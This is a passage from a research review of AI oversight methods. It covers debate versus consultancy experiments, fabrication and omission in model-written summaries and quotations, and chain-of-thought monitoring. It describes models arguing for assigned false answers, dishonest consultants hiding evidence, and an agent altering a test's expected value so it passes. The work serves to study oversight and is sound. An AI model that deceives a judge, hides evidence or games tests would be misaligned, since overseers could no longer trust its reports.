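Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. The judge read the debaters' arguments and certified quotations, and could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. In 91% of debates the judge began within five percentage points of 50/50, so nearly everything the judge learned came from the debaters.

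Judges earned a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is their final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds they requested. The penalty for each extra round is small. If a judge has given 80% to the right answer, raising that to about 83% offsets it.

The study compared debate with *consultancy*, which later experiments also used as a baseline. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, assigned at random with even odds, and the judge questions the consultant. A judge who always or never believed the consultant would be right half the time.

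With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and used 61% as much quoted evidence. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, while the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate. The researchers expected that as experts became more skilled, obscured evidence would become a bigger problem in consultancy and omissions by honest debaters would become a smaller one in debate.

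One limitation of the study is that most of its 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Another is that the researchers introduced consultancy several months after the debates had begun, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues got a better result from models a few months later. They used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens and kept only hard questions, which every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had. The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

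Two copies of the same model debated for three rounds. In each round they wrote simultaneously and could reply to each other's earlier arguments. Software checked their quotations against the story. A consultant also had three rounds but wrote alone. To keep the amount of text equal, each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300.

The debaters were also optimized to persuade. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that wasn't given the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

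| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The 89% comes from the people who originally tested the questions, and Khan and colleagues consider it a low estimate because they later removed ambiguous questions. Even so, human judges of a debate were nearly as accurate as people who had read the story. Model judges of a debate closed about three-fifths of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story. With a consultant, they did little better than a judge who always or never believed the consultant.

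Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, but they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is consistent with the idea that a rival supplies the evidence an interested party leaves out.

The human results come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges, but cover only 47 questions. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. In the debates without questioning, discarding every verdict with a confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions, and judges were right about 94% of those. An overseer could use the same rule to decide which cases need a full reading.

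### Quotes only, arguments only, or both

These debates combined verified quotations with free argument, so the main results can't show which of the two helped the judge. Khan and colleagues separated them in an appendix, using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. They ran three versions of debate and consultancy, in which the experts could pass on only quotations, only arguments, or both.

Judges were most accurate with quotations only (the extractive design) and least accurate with arguments only (the generative design). With both (the mixed design), their accuracy fell in between, well below their accuracy with quotations alone. No other experiment discussed in this section compares all three designs on the same task with the same models.

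Arguments alone fail because the judge cannot check them against the story. Suppose the question is why a captain in a story abandons his ship. One debater writes that he feared a mutiny, and the other that the engine was failing. Without quotations, the judge has two confident accounts and no way to tell which matches the story. Khan and colleagues expect any debate without verifiable evidence to have this problem, because the dishonest side can invent a story in which its answer is right.

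Arguments also did harm when the judge had quotations, which is more surprising. An ideal judge could ignore the arguments and do at least as well as with the same quotations alone, but the arguments evidently influenced the model. Khan and colleagues found that free text of any kind made the dishonest side more persuasive. In the example of the captain, a line such as "he left the bridge without a word" fits either explanation, and a debater allowed to add commentary can supply the missing motive. Space may also have mattered, since under a word limit arguments leave less room for quotations.

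Khan and colleagues nevertheless allowed arguments in their main experiments, because people find such debates more natural to read and the format is closer to how people use language models. The 76% and 88% figures therefore come from the design that ranked second in the appendix. Human judges still seem to have relied mostly on the quotations, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they did.

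This comparison is the best available evidence for extraction, but it used only one judge, a model that is now old, and no people took part. The closest evidence from human judges comes from Parrish and colleagues. Arguments lowered accuracy slightly but not significantly in that work, though the judges could consult the story.

The experts were also assigned a side to argue, and half of them had to defend a false answer. The "arguments only" condition therefore measures the effect of a generative intermediary that is trying to win. A model that summarizes a log in good faith will make mistakes, but it has no answer to defend, so letting it write freely could do much less harm.

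In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) read the same appendix less favorably, suggesting that the judges' accuracy on these stories comes mostly from quote checking rather than argument. If so, the experiments test verified evidence better than they test debate. They add that a quote-checking tool may be unrealistic in the setting debate is meant for, where the overseer is weaker than the system and not merely less informed. This is less of a concern for agent logs, because software can match a quotation against the log however capable the agent is.

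### Why judges got it wrong

Khan and colleagues read through all 161 cases in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, which was 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. They assigned one or more causes to each. The commonest were:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancy | Share of wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
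| Honest side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not answer the other side's arguments | – | 26% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Right answer was only implied by the story | 4% | 14% |

Omission is the main problem in both arrangements. Dishonest consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answers and avoided the ones that refuted them. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often got none and couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. Investors in Dye's model face the same uncertainty when a manager stays silent.

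In the debates, the honest side usually had an incentive to show the decisive passage but didn't. The story often contained a line that would have settled the question, and the debater overlooked it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. A better model would presumably make these mistakes less often. It would help less with questions whose answers are only implied or are hard to show in a quotation. Extraction itself is the limit for those questions, because no passage contains the answer.

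Checking quotations didn't fully protect the judges either. Some model judges gave weight to quotations the software had labeled unverified, despite instructions not to. The danger was greatest with weaker debaters, which produced more fake quotations. A designer can avoid the problem by deleting quotations that fail the check instead of labeling them.

Model judges had other biases that verified quotations did not remove. They favored longer arguments, which is why Khan and colleagues imposed word limits. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and could assign more than 98% confidence to its verdict both times.

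### Tasks without a hidden text

Reading comprehension suits quotation unusually well, so Kenton and colleagues tried debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not read the article, as in the earlier experiments. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

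On the tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate again beat both consultancy and unaided guessing, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four. But every judge did best when it read the article itself, so these results give no reason to use debate when the judge can read the source.

When no article was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5 judges slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. In earlier preliminary trials by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 judging debates between copies of itself did worse on nine of ten tests than a single model answering in the usual way. In the same trials, Claude 2, a weaker model judging GPT-4 debaters, gained nothing on a broad test of academic knowledge. Most of the measured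 benefit of debate thus comes from passing on information that the judge lacks.

Kenton and colleagues also questioned the baseline, because an assigned consultant defends a false answer half the time, far more often than most real systems would. They tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. On the tasks with a hidden article, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge could score 88% by always agreeing with it. Judges were more accurate with this kind of consultant than in *open debate*, where one debater chooses its answer and an opponent argues for the other.

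The drawback is that the judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they rejected many more wrong answers, at the price of rejecting some right ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the intermediary is right. Call that share *q*. If a judge is correct with probability *a* when the intermediary is right and *b* when it is wrong, the judge's overall accuracy is

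*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

In an invented example, a judge using consultancy is correct 95% of the time when the system is right (*a* = 0.95) and 10% of the time when it is wrong (*b* = 0.10). With debate, the figures are 85% and 50%. If the system is right 88% of the time (*q* = 0.88), the judge's overall accuracy is about 85% with consultancy and about 81% with debate. At *q* = 0.5, it is 52.5% with consultancy and 67.5% with debate, and the two are equal at *q* = 0.8. A reliable intermediary may therefore be best left unopposed if the goal is to be right on average. But oversight usually aims to catch the cases where the system is wrong, and debate does that better at any value of *q*.

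### Later work on debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates instead of only prompting them. It also split the benefit of debate into parts by adding *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never reply to each other.

| Arrangement | Easier questions | Harder questions |
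|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both sets of questions. On the easier set, nearly all of that gain came from hearing both sides, and the exchange between them added only 0.3 points. On the harder set, the exchange added 3.7 points. Judges were as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from three rounds over one, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two. In an extractive design, two intermediaries that search the same record for opposite conclusions may therefore provide most of the benefit without answering each other.

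*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used the same reading-comprehension questions to study how debating strategies evolve. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the debate transcript. The paper measures persuasiveness by how often a debater wins when each side has argued for both answers.

Other recent studies let the judge see the material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge has the problem and a proposed answer, and the hard part is checking the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before debates on subjects outside their expertise, to see whether debate could change mistaken beliefs. It could for people but not for weaker models, which is a reason for caution about treating a model judge as a stand-in for a person. Neither study depends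 on a record hidden from the judge, so neither tests whether a judge is better off with extracts or with paraphrase.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that a stronger judge does not need less evidence. Model judges looked for errors in answers based on a source text, once with the source and once without it. A frontier model without the source did worse than a mid-tier model that had it. Judges without the source also marked 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% for judges who could see it. Many of the errors contradicted the source but were consistent with the rest of the answer, so a judge could not have found them by reading the answer alone. The study covers only a narrow range of judges, but its explanation, that a judge can't recover a distinction absent from what it sees, applies to any judge.

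### What a story cannot test

In all the experiments with hidden stories, the judge lacks only information, because anyone who reads the decisive line of a science-fiction story will understand it. An overseer who lacks expertise, however, may have every relevant line of a program or proof and still not see what is wrong with it.

Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic-puzzle cases in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict, and 11 of them came down to a logical error by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. More quotations would not have helped, because the judge already had all the text. It needed an explanation it could follow, which a strictly extractive intermediary can't write. On tasks like this, the ranking of quotations above arguments might well be reversed.

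Kenton and colleagues try to bridge the two situations in one of their tasks. It uses very difficult science questions and gives the debaters, but not the judge, an expert's explanation of the right answer. This makes a hard subject suitable for a debate with quotations. But someone has to write the explanation first, and where oversight is most needed, no trusted expert may have done so.

A story is also an unusually reliable record. If the narrator says that the engine failed, it failed, whereas an agent's account of its own work may be false. Each question about the story also has two possible answers, and careful readers agree on which is right, so both sides know what to look for. Someone reviewing a log may instead be asking whether anything went wrong, and no one can assign an advocate to argue for a problem that nobody has thought of.

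The honest side may have looked stronger than it was because the models were reluctant to lie. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, probably because their developers had trained them to be honest. Choosing the most plausible wrong answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, so a model with a real motive to deceive would be a harder opponent.

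Finally, the stories are short, at about 7,000 tokens, while an agent's log can be hundreds of times longer. Honest debaters overlooked decisive passages even though they could read the full story before every argument.

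## Measured errors in summaries and quotations

Even an impartial intermediary can invent or omit information. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly with news articles, scientific papers and meetings. Agent logs are longer and messier, so the results are only a rough guide to how a generative intermediary would perform in oversight.

### How researchers count fabrications

The most direct method is to have people compare each summary with its source. This is slow, so samples tend to be small. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries by three models, on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models averaged 2.73 for conveying statistics correctly but 1.55 for avoiding claims that the trial record didn't support. If the annotator gave only whole-number scores, at least 23 of the 51 pairs got the lowest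 score for unsupported claims.

An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a summary for patients might correctly explain a medical term that the trial record doesn't explain. But a judge who can't read the record needs to know which statements come from it, and even a helpful addition makes it harder to tell.

Larger studies use software to make the comparison. One approach splits a summary into single claims and checks each separately. For example, "The agent edited two files and ran the tests, which passed" makes three claims. If the agent edited the files but never ran the tests, only the first claim has support.

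Another approach uses an *entailment model*, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. FactCC, an early example, gives a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence of a summary. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) points out that such verdicts don't measure severity, so a slightly loose paraphrase can count the same as a complete invention.

The best-known public ranking of how often language models fabricate when they summarize comes from the company Vectara, which estimates the rates with its own detection model. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the ranking covered more than 130 models, but the articles they summarized had a median length of only about 217 words. A model that rarely fabricates at that length may do so more often when it summarizes a log of several million characters.

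### Why omissions are harder to count

Checking each claim in a summary against the source can reveal fabrications but not omissions. One way to find omissions is to list the claims in the source and look for each one in the summary. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with news articles, using language models to list the claims. GPT-4o found an average of 22.4 claims per article, while a Gemma model found only 14.0. A summary that kept ten claims would therefore score about 45% against a list of 22 and 71% against a list of 14. A low score also might not indicate a fault, because a summary has to leave out most of its source.

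*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether automatic methods can detect when a meeting summary omits an important fact. It uses 80 pairs of summaries that are alike except that one leaves out a fact chosen in advance as important, such as the reason for a decision, a qualification or a quantity. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen summary without the fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen summary with it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

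The best existing method tested, an entailment model, scored only 0.640. A small language model scored 0.552, barely better than guessing, when given the source and the summary and asked eight times whether the summary omitted something. A larger and newer model might do better.

Their own method changes the source instead of inspecting the summary. Suppose a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. The method changes this to "nearly two thirds" and measures how much less likely the same summary now looks to a language model. For a summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, the likelihood score is the average log-probability per token:

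ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *X*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁).

If *X*′ is the altered source, the drop is ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′). The drop should be large if the summary mentions three quarters of schools, because the summary should then fit the altered source noticeably worse, and close to zero if it never mentions the figure.

With one alteration per fact, this method scored between 0.713 and 0.779, depending on the language model. Averaging over up to three alterations raised the scores to between 0.764 and 0.825. However, the summaries also became less likely when the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning. Subtracting that effect lowered the single-alteration scores to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than the entailment model. Much of the method's apparent success may therefore come from sensitivity to wording.

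The method also requires someone to name the missing fact first. That is fine for comparing summarizers in a laboratory, but a judge who already knew which fact to ask about could search the log for it. The omissions that matter most in oversight are often ones the judge has no reason to suspect.

### Recent models and long documents

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The material came from five collections, including one of very long documents and one of European legal texts in 24 languages. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

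The raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. This is a problem for a judge who sees only the summary, because coherence is the only one of these qualities that can be assessed without the source.

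Liu and colleagues also split the summaries into claims and checked them with four automatic methods. Human summaries scored higher on all four, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. The methods check whether claims agree with outside knowledge, so a claim that is true but absent from the source can pass. That is reasonable for summaries of a science article, where a good writer might add background. The same methods would be useless for summaries of an agent's log, because no outside source records whether the agent deleted a file.

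When claims were checked against the source alone, human summaries fell below the models' average in only one collection, science news, where writers had been invited to explain technical terms. So the models' disadvantage doesn't seem to be an artifact of using outside knowledge.

These figures show that recent models still lag behind careful people, but none of them is a rate of fabrication or omission. A gap of 0.3 points on a five-point scale could come from a few serious inventions or from many slightly vague sentences. The main results also combine long documents with shorter ones. For both reasons, an overseer can't use the figures to predict how many false statements a summary of a log will contain.

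Developers might hope to reduce errors by having the model extract evidence before it writes. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested this along with seven other strategies. In one strategy, GPT-4.1 first picked out important sentences, then wrote a summary from those sentences and the full document. In another, it linked each summary sentence to supporting sentences in the document. They also tested a plain instruction to summarize and three models trained to reason before answering: o1, o3 and GPT-5. The test covered eight document collections, and the one with the longest documents averaged about 6,500 tokens per document.

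By two automatic measures of agreement with the source, the three reasoning models were more faithful on average than GPT-4.1 with any of the eight strategies, and GPT-5 was the most faithful. The plain instruction compared well with the more elaborate strategies. Giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably help and sometimes made the summaries less faithful. In mixed designs, asking a model to quote or cite as it works may therefore do little for accuracy by itself, but the quotations and links still let someone else check the result.

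Across the twelve set-ups, those whose summaries were more similar to human-written ones tended to be less faithful to the source (correlation of −0.685). Yuan and Zhang also found that a language model rated the summaries more faithful than people did. A developer who relies on either measure could therefore choose a less accurate intermediary without noticing.

### Findings that grow in the retelling

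Some errors are hard to classify as either fabrication or omission. Suppose a drug reduced pain in a study of 40 women who took it for six weeks, and a summary reads "the drug reduces pain." The writer has only left out details, but the summary's claim is broader than the study's.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for overgeneralization. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts, even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so general progress won't necessarily fix the problem. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

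The same error could easily occur in the summary of a log. An agent might report that the tests in one folder passed, and the intermediary might shorten this to "the tests passed". Splitting the summary into claims doesn't help much, because a lenient checker will find a passage about passing tests and accept the claim. An exact quotation of the agent's sentence would keep the words "in one folder", unless the intermediary cut them.

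### Errors that pass upward

When a log is too long for any model to read at once, the intermediary has to summarize it in pieces and then summarize the summaries. In an early study of this approach, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the whole book. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

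At the upper levels, the model works from earlier summaries rather than the book. If the first summary confuses two characters or leaves out a detail, the model can't correct the mistake or restore the detail later. Small losses also add up. If each round keeps an important fact 90% of the time, the fact will survive three rounds only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

One strategy that Yuan and Zhang tested avoids part of this problem. The model summarizes each section of a document, then writes the final summary from both the section summaries and the original document. The model can correct a mistake in a section summary this way, but only if the whole document fits into its input. Anthropic's monitoring system, which also summarizes summaries, relies instead on citations that lead a human reviewer back to particular interactions.

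### Quotations that nothing checks

In February 2025, the BBC published a test of how well ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from free versions of the same four assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. The share was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least.

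The 13% is a share of quotations and the 12% is a share of answers, so the two figures don't show whether quoting improved between the studies. An answer with several quotations is more likely to contain a faulty one. If 5% of quotations were faulty and the errors were independent, about 14% of answers with three quotations would contain at least one faulty quotation. In the EBU's comparison of only the answers that BBC journalists had rated in each round, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

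Some of the quotations were invented. When a user asked whether the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini quoted a description of him as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that wasn't in the source it cited. Others were closer to paraphrase. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She had said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is similar, but the more formal wording loses her anger, and a reader would assume the words were hers.

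String matching would catch both of these errors. It would miss another, in which ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky, because the quoted words are in the source. The same could happen with an agent's log, where it matters a great deal whether a sentence came from the user, the agent or a web page the agent had opened. A source locator would let the judge check who wrote the sentence.

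String matching also depends on quotation marks. The American broadcaster NPR noted that one Perplexity answer mixed copied sentences with paraphrases without marking the copied ones. Software that checks only marked quotations would have nothing to check in that answer.

The assistants' source links were a bigger problem than their quotations. In 31% of all answers, journalists found a significant problem with sourcing, such as a missing source or a link to a page that didn't support the claim. The figure was 72% for Gemini and at most 24% for each of the other assistants. In one case, ChatGPT wrongly stated that Pope Francis was still alive and in office, and cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, a Finnish broadcaster, as partial support for its account of him. A mixed design that requires locators but never checks them could have the same problem.

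Assistants that search the web have a harder task than an intermediary that reads a single log, because they must also find the right sources. The models in the study were also weaker than current ones. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the study in July 2026, when the answers were more than a year old. Even so, the results are a good reason to check quotations automatically, particularly since some judges in Khan's debates believed quotations that the software had labeled unverified.

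### What happened when quotations had to be genuine

GopherCite, the question-answering model from 2022, can quote only text found in its documents, which makes misquotation impossible. Without this restriction, the largest version of the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its initial training.

To answer a question, GopherCite searched Google and generated several candidate answers, each with a quotation from one of the pages it found. A second model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then chose among them. Menick and colleagues asked people whether the chosen answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Answers to 115 short factual questions met both standards 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence selected by human annotators. The rate was 67% for 121 questions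 that called for longer explanations.

The system could also decline to answer when the second model gave every candidate a low score. Declining about 30% of questions raised the success rates to more than 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. An intermediary could similarly tell the judge that it had found no good evidence, which would be more useful than a weak quotation.

Training mattered at least as much as the restriction on quoting. Menick and colleagues also tried the restriction on a version of the model that had seen only a few examples of the task. On the explanation questions, people found 21% of its answers both plausible and supported. The figure was 42% for a simpler method, in which the model wrote an answer freely and software then found the most similar passage in the search results. The restricted model's quotations were all exact, but they often didn't support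 its answers.

The second model was given only what a user would see, which was the question, the answer and the quotation, and not the page the quotation came from. This kept it from approving an answer for reasons hidden from the user, but also from penalizing a quotation for what it left out. Training a system on such ratings rewards quotations that are convincing on their own, whether or not they represent the page fairly.

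One test of GopherCite used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to bring out common misconceptions. People rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% as both true and informative. Both ratings covered the same answers, so at least 37% of them met the first standard but failed the second. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted text about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

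These quotations are genuine, and they loosely support the answers. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has no passage to support the true answer. The model did better on a question about how much of the brain people use, because an article had debunked the myth that they use only a tenth.

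An agent's log has the same gap, since it rarely records what the agent failed to do. Menick and colleagues also mention that no short quotation could establish some claims, such as the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles on plants contain the word "foam". A reviewer who asks how often an agent ignored an error message faces the same problem. Ordinary software can count the error messages, but an intermediary that may only quote can't report the total.

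### Training a model to quote more

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) train a model to quote more often, without forcing it to. Their method, *quote-tuning*, has the model write several answers to each question. Software scores each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that also appear in a trusted collection of texts, here Wikipedia. They then train the model on pairs of these answers to prefer the one with the higher score. The answers in each pair are similar in length so that the model doesn't simply learn to write more.

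Quote-tuning raised a small Llama 2 model's average score from 34.9% to 54.5%. Telling the original model to use information it could attribute to Wikipedia raised the score only to 36.2%. In one example, the original model answered that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. After quote-tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and 60.6% of the answer's strings matched Wikipedia.

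This model quotes from memory, whereas an intermediary would have the record to copy from. The scoring method could be useful for both, since it shows a reader which parts of a text still need checking. But a 25-character string is only about five words, so a model could join several of them into a sentence that the source never contained and still score highly. The method therefore can't replace checking whole quotations.

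### Five ways in which genuine extracts go wrong

Zhang, Wan and Bansal measured how often extracts mislead even when nothing in them is invented. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles and had people check all 1,600 summaries for five types of error. Two types involve *coreference*, the link between a word such as "he" or "that" and the thing it refers to. Two others involve *discourse*, the way words such as "but" connect statements.

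| Type of error | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | An army team's plan to clean up Mount Everest begins "That's why" and follows a sentence about climbers failing to reach the top. In the article, it followed a sentence about their trash. | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | "He eats an apple", from a text about Jack and John, with nothing to show which of them "he" is | 15.4% |
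| Incorrect discourse | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight on into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A summary starts with "But they do leave their trash", and the reader never learns what "but" refers back to | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | A selection of sentences about a steak-eating contest suggests that the football players and wrestlers won it | 4.9% |

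Overall, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one of these errors. The last type, being misleading in some other way, depends most on opinion. The annotators worked in pairs. At least one annotator in a pair judged 149 summaries misleading in this way, but both agreed on just 79, and the 4.9% figure includes only those.

This 30.3% isn't comparable to a fabrication rate for generative summaries, because most of the errors are incomplete references or connections, which leave the reader puzzled but don't introduce false claims. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse introduce claims that don't follow from the article. Together they affected at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or about 5%.

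A 2018 study that Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite found that about 30% of generative summaries of articles from the same collection contained something that didn't follow from the article. That is about six times the rate for extractive summaries, and it is the fairest comparison available between the two designs. They also cite a study with a broader definition of error, closer to their own, which found problems in about 42% of generative summaries. They found problems in 30.3% of extractive summaries, so the advantage of extraction is much smaller by that measure.

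Both comparisons are rough, because different people did the rating and the definitions don't match exactly. They are also old, and the generative systems were much weaker than current language models, which would probably fabricate less on such short articles. A current model would presumably also choose better extracts.

The newer studies don't allow a similar comparison. Liu and colleagues report ratings and average scores, Peters and Chin-Yee count one kind of error in scientific summaries, and the EBU counts answers with faulty quotations, including quotations attributed to the wrong person. Subtracting one figure from another would not show how much an extractive rule reduces errors. To measure that, researchers would need to have the same current model both extract from and summarize the same records, then count errors in both outputs by the same definition.

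Automatic checks are poor at detecting misleading extracts. Zhang, Wan and Bansal compared existing measures of summary quality with the annotators' findings, and FactCC's scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the overall number of error types. FactCC checks each sentence against the source, and every sentence in an extract comes from the source. The best existing measure reached 0.37. They then built a tool that looks for dangling references, broken connections and differences in tone, and it reached 0.54. However, the tool was almost useless at finding the fifth type of error, where its correlation with the annotators' findings was 0.04.

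### Making an extract understandable on its own

The simplest system in the study, which copied the first three sentences of each article, made the fewest errors. Because those sentences were consecutive, most references and connections stayed intact. Systems that picked sentences from the middle of an article were more likely to separate a pronoun from the noun it referred to. But an overseer can't rely on just the first three lines of a log, and the important line may be thousands of lines away from the one that explains it.

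Suppose a log contains these three sentences: "There are two backups, an old one and one from this morning. The old one is corrupt. I deleted it." If an extractive intermediary quotes only "I deleted it", it has found the right event, but the judge can't tell what the agent deleted. Adding the previous sentence helps only a little, because the judge still doesn't know what "the old one" is. Quoting all three sentences makes the meaning clear but lengthens the extract from 3 words to 20. If the judge has time to read only a few hundred words, context for one event leaves less room for evidence about others.

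Alternatively, the intermediary could rewrite the sentence as "I deleted the old backup," which is only five words long and needs no further context. However, the intermediary would then be generative, and an exact-match check would reject the sentence because it is not in the log. If the intermediary misunderstood the passage, it might instead write "I deleted this morning's backup." A judge could easily mistake this fabrication for a quotation because it is written in the agent's voice.

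Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried a small version of such rewriting. Their tool flagged 32 cases of incorrect coreference, of which 28 were real. A simple program then replaced the misleading word with the first mention of the right person or thing in the article. It repaired 16 of the 28 correctly. The annotators had found 60 such errors in total, so the tool and the program together fixed only about a quarter of them. A current language model would probably do better than this program, but it could also change the meaning in more ways.

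Journalists put their own additions to a quotation in square brackets, a convention that reduces the problem. The intermediary could write "I deleted [the old backup]" and attach a locator for the sentence that identifies the backup. Software could then match the words outside the brackets, and the judge would know that the words inside came from the intermediary. The rule would need to limit what brackets may replace, for example to pronouns. Otherwise, "I [kept] it" would pass as a quotation of "I deleted it".

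## Reading a model's reasoning in full, in extracts or in summary

A model's chain of thought can show why it did something, which its actions often leave unclear. In the example of the altered test, the agent changed the expected value from 12 to 15. A monitor that sees only this edit can't tell whether the agent meant to correct the total or just to make the test pass. If the agent had first written "changing the test is quicker than finding the bug", a monitor that read this would know that the edit was meant to make the test pass.

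A developer can let a monitor read a model's actions alone, its full chain of thought, extracts from the chain of thought or a summary of it. The most systematic measurements compare reading the full chain of thought with reading the actions alone.

### How much the reasoning adds to the actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In each, one model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The researchers establish the right answer separately, so they can score the monitor.

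In some of the evaluations, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the model's answer. In others, they use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that the researchers can measure, such as whether a program games its tests.

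OpenAI's score, *g-mean²*, multiplies the rate at which the monitor flags cases that have the property by the rate at which it clears cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

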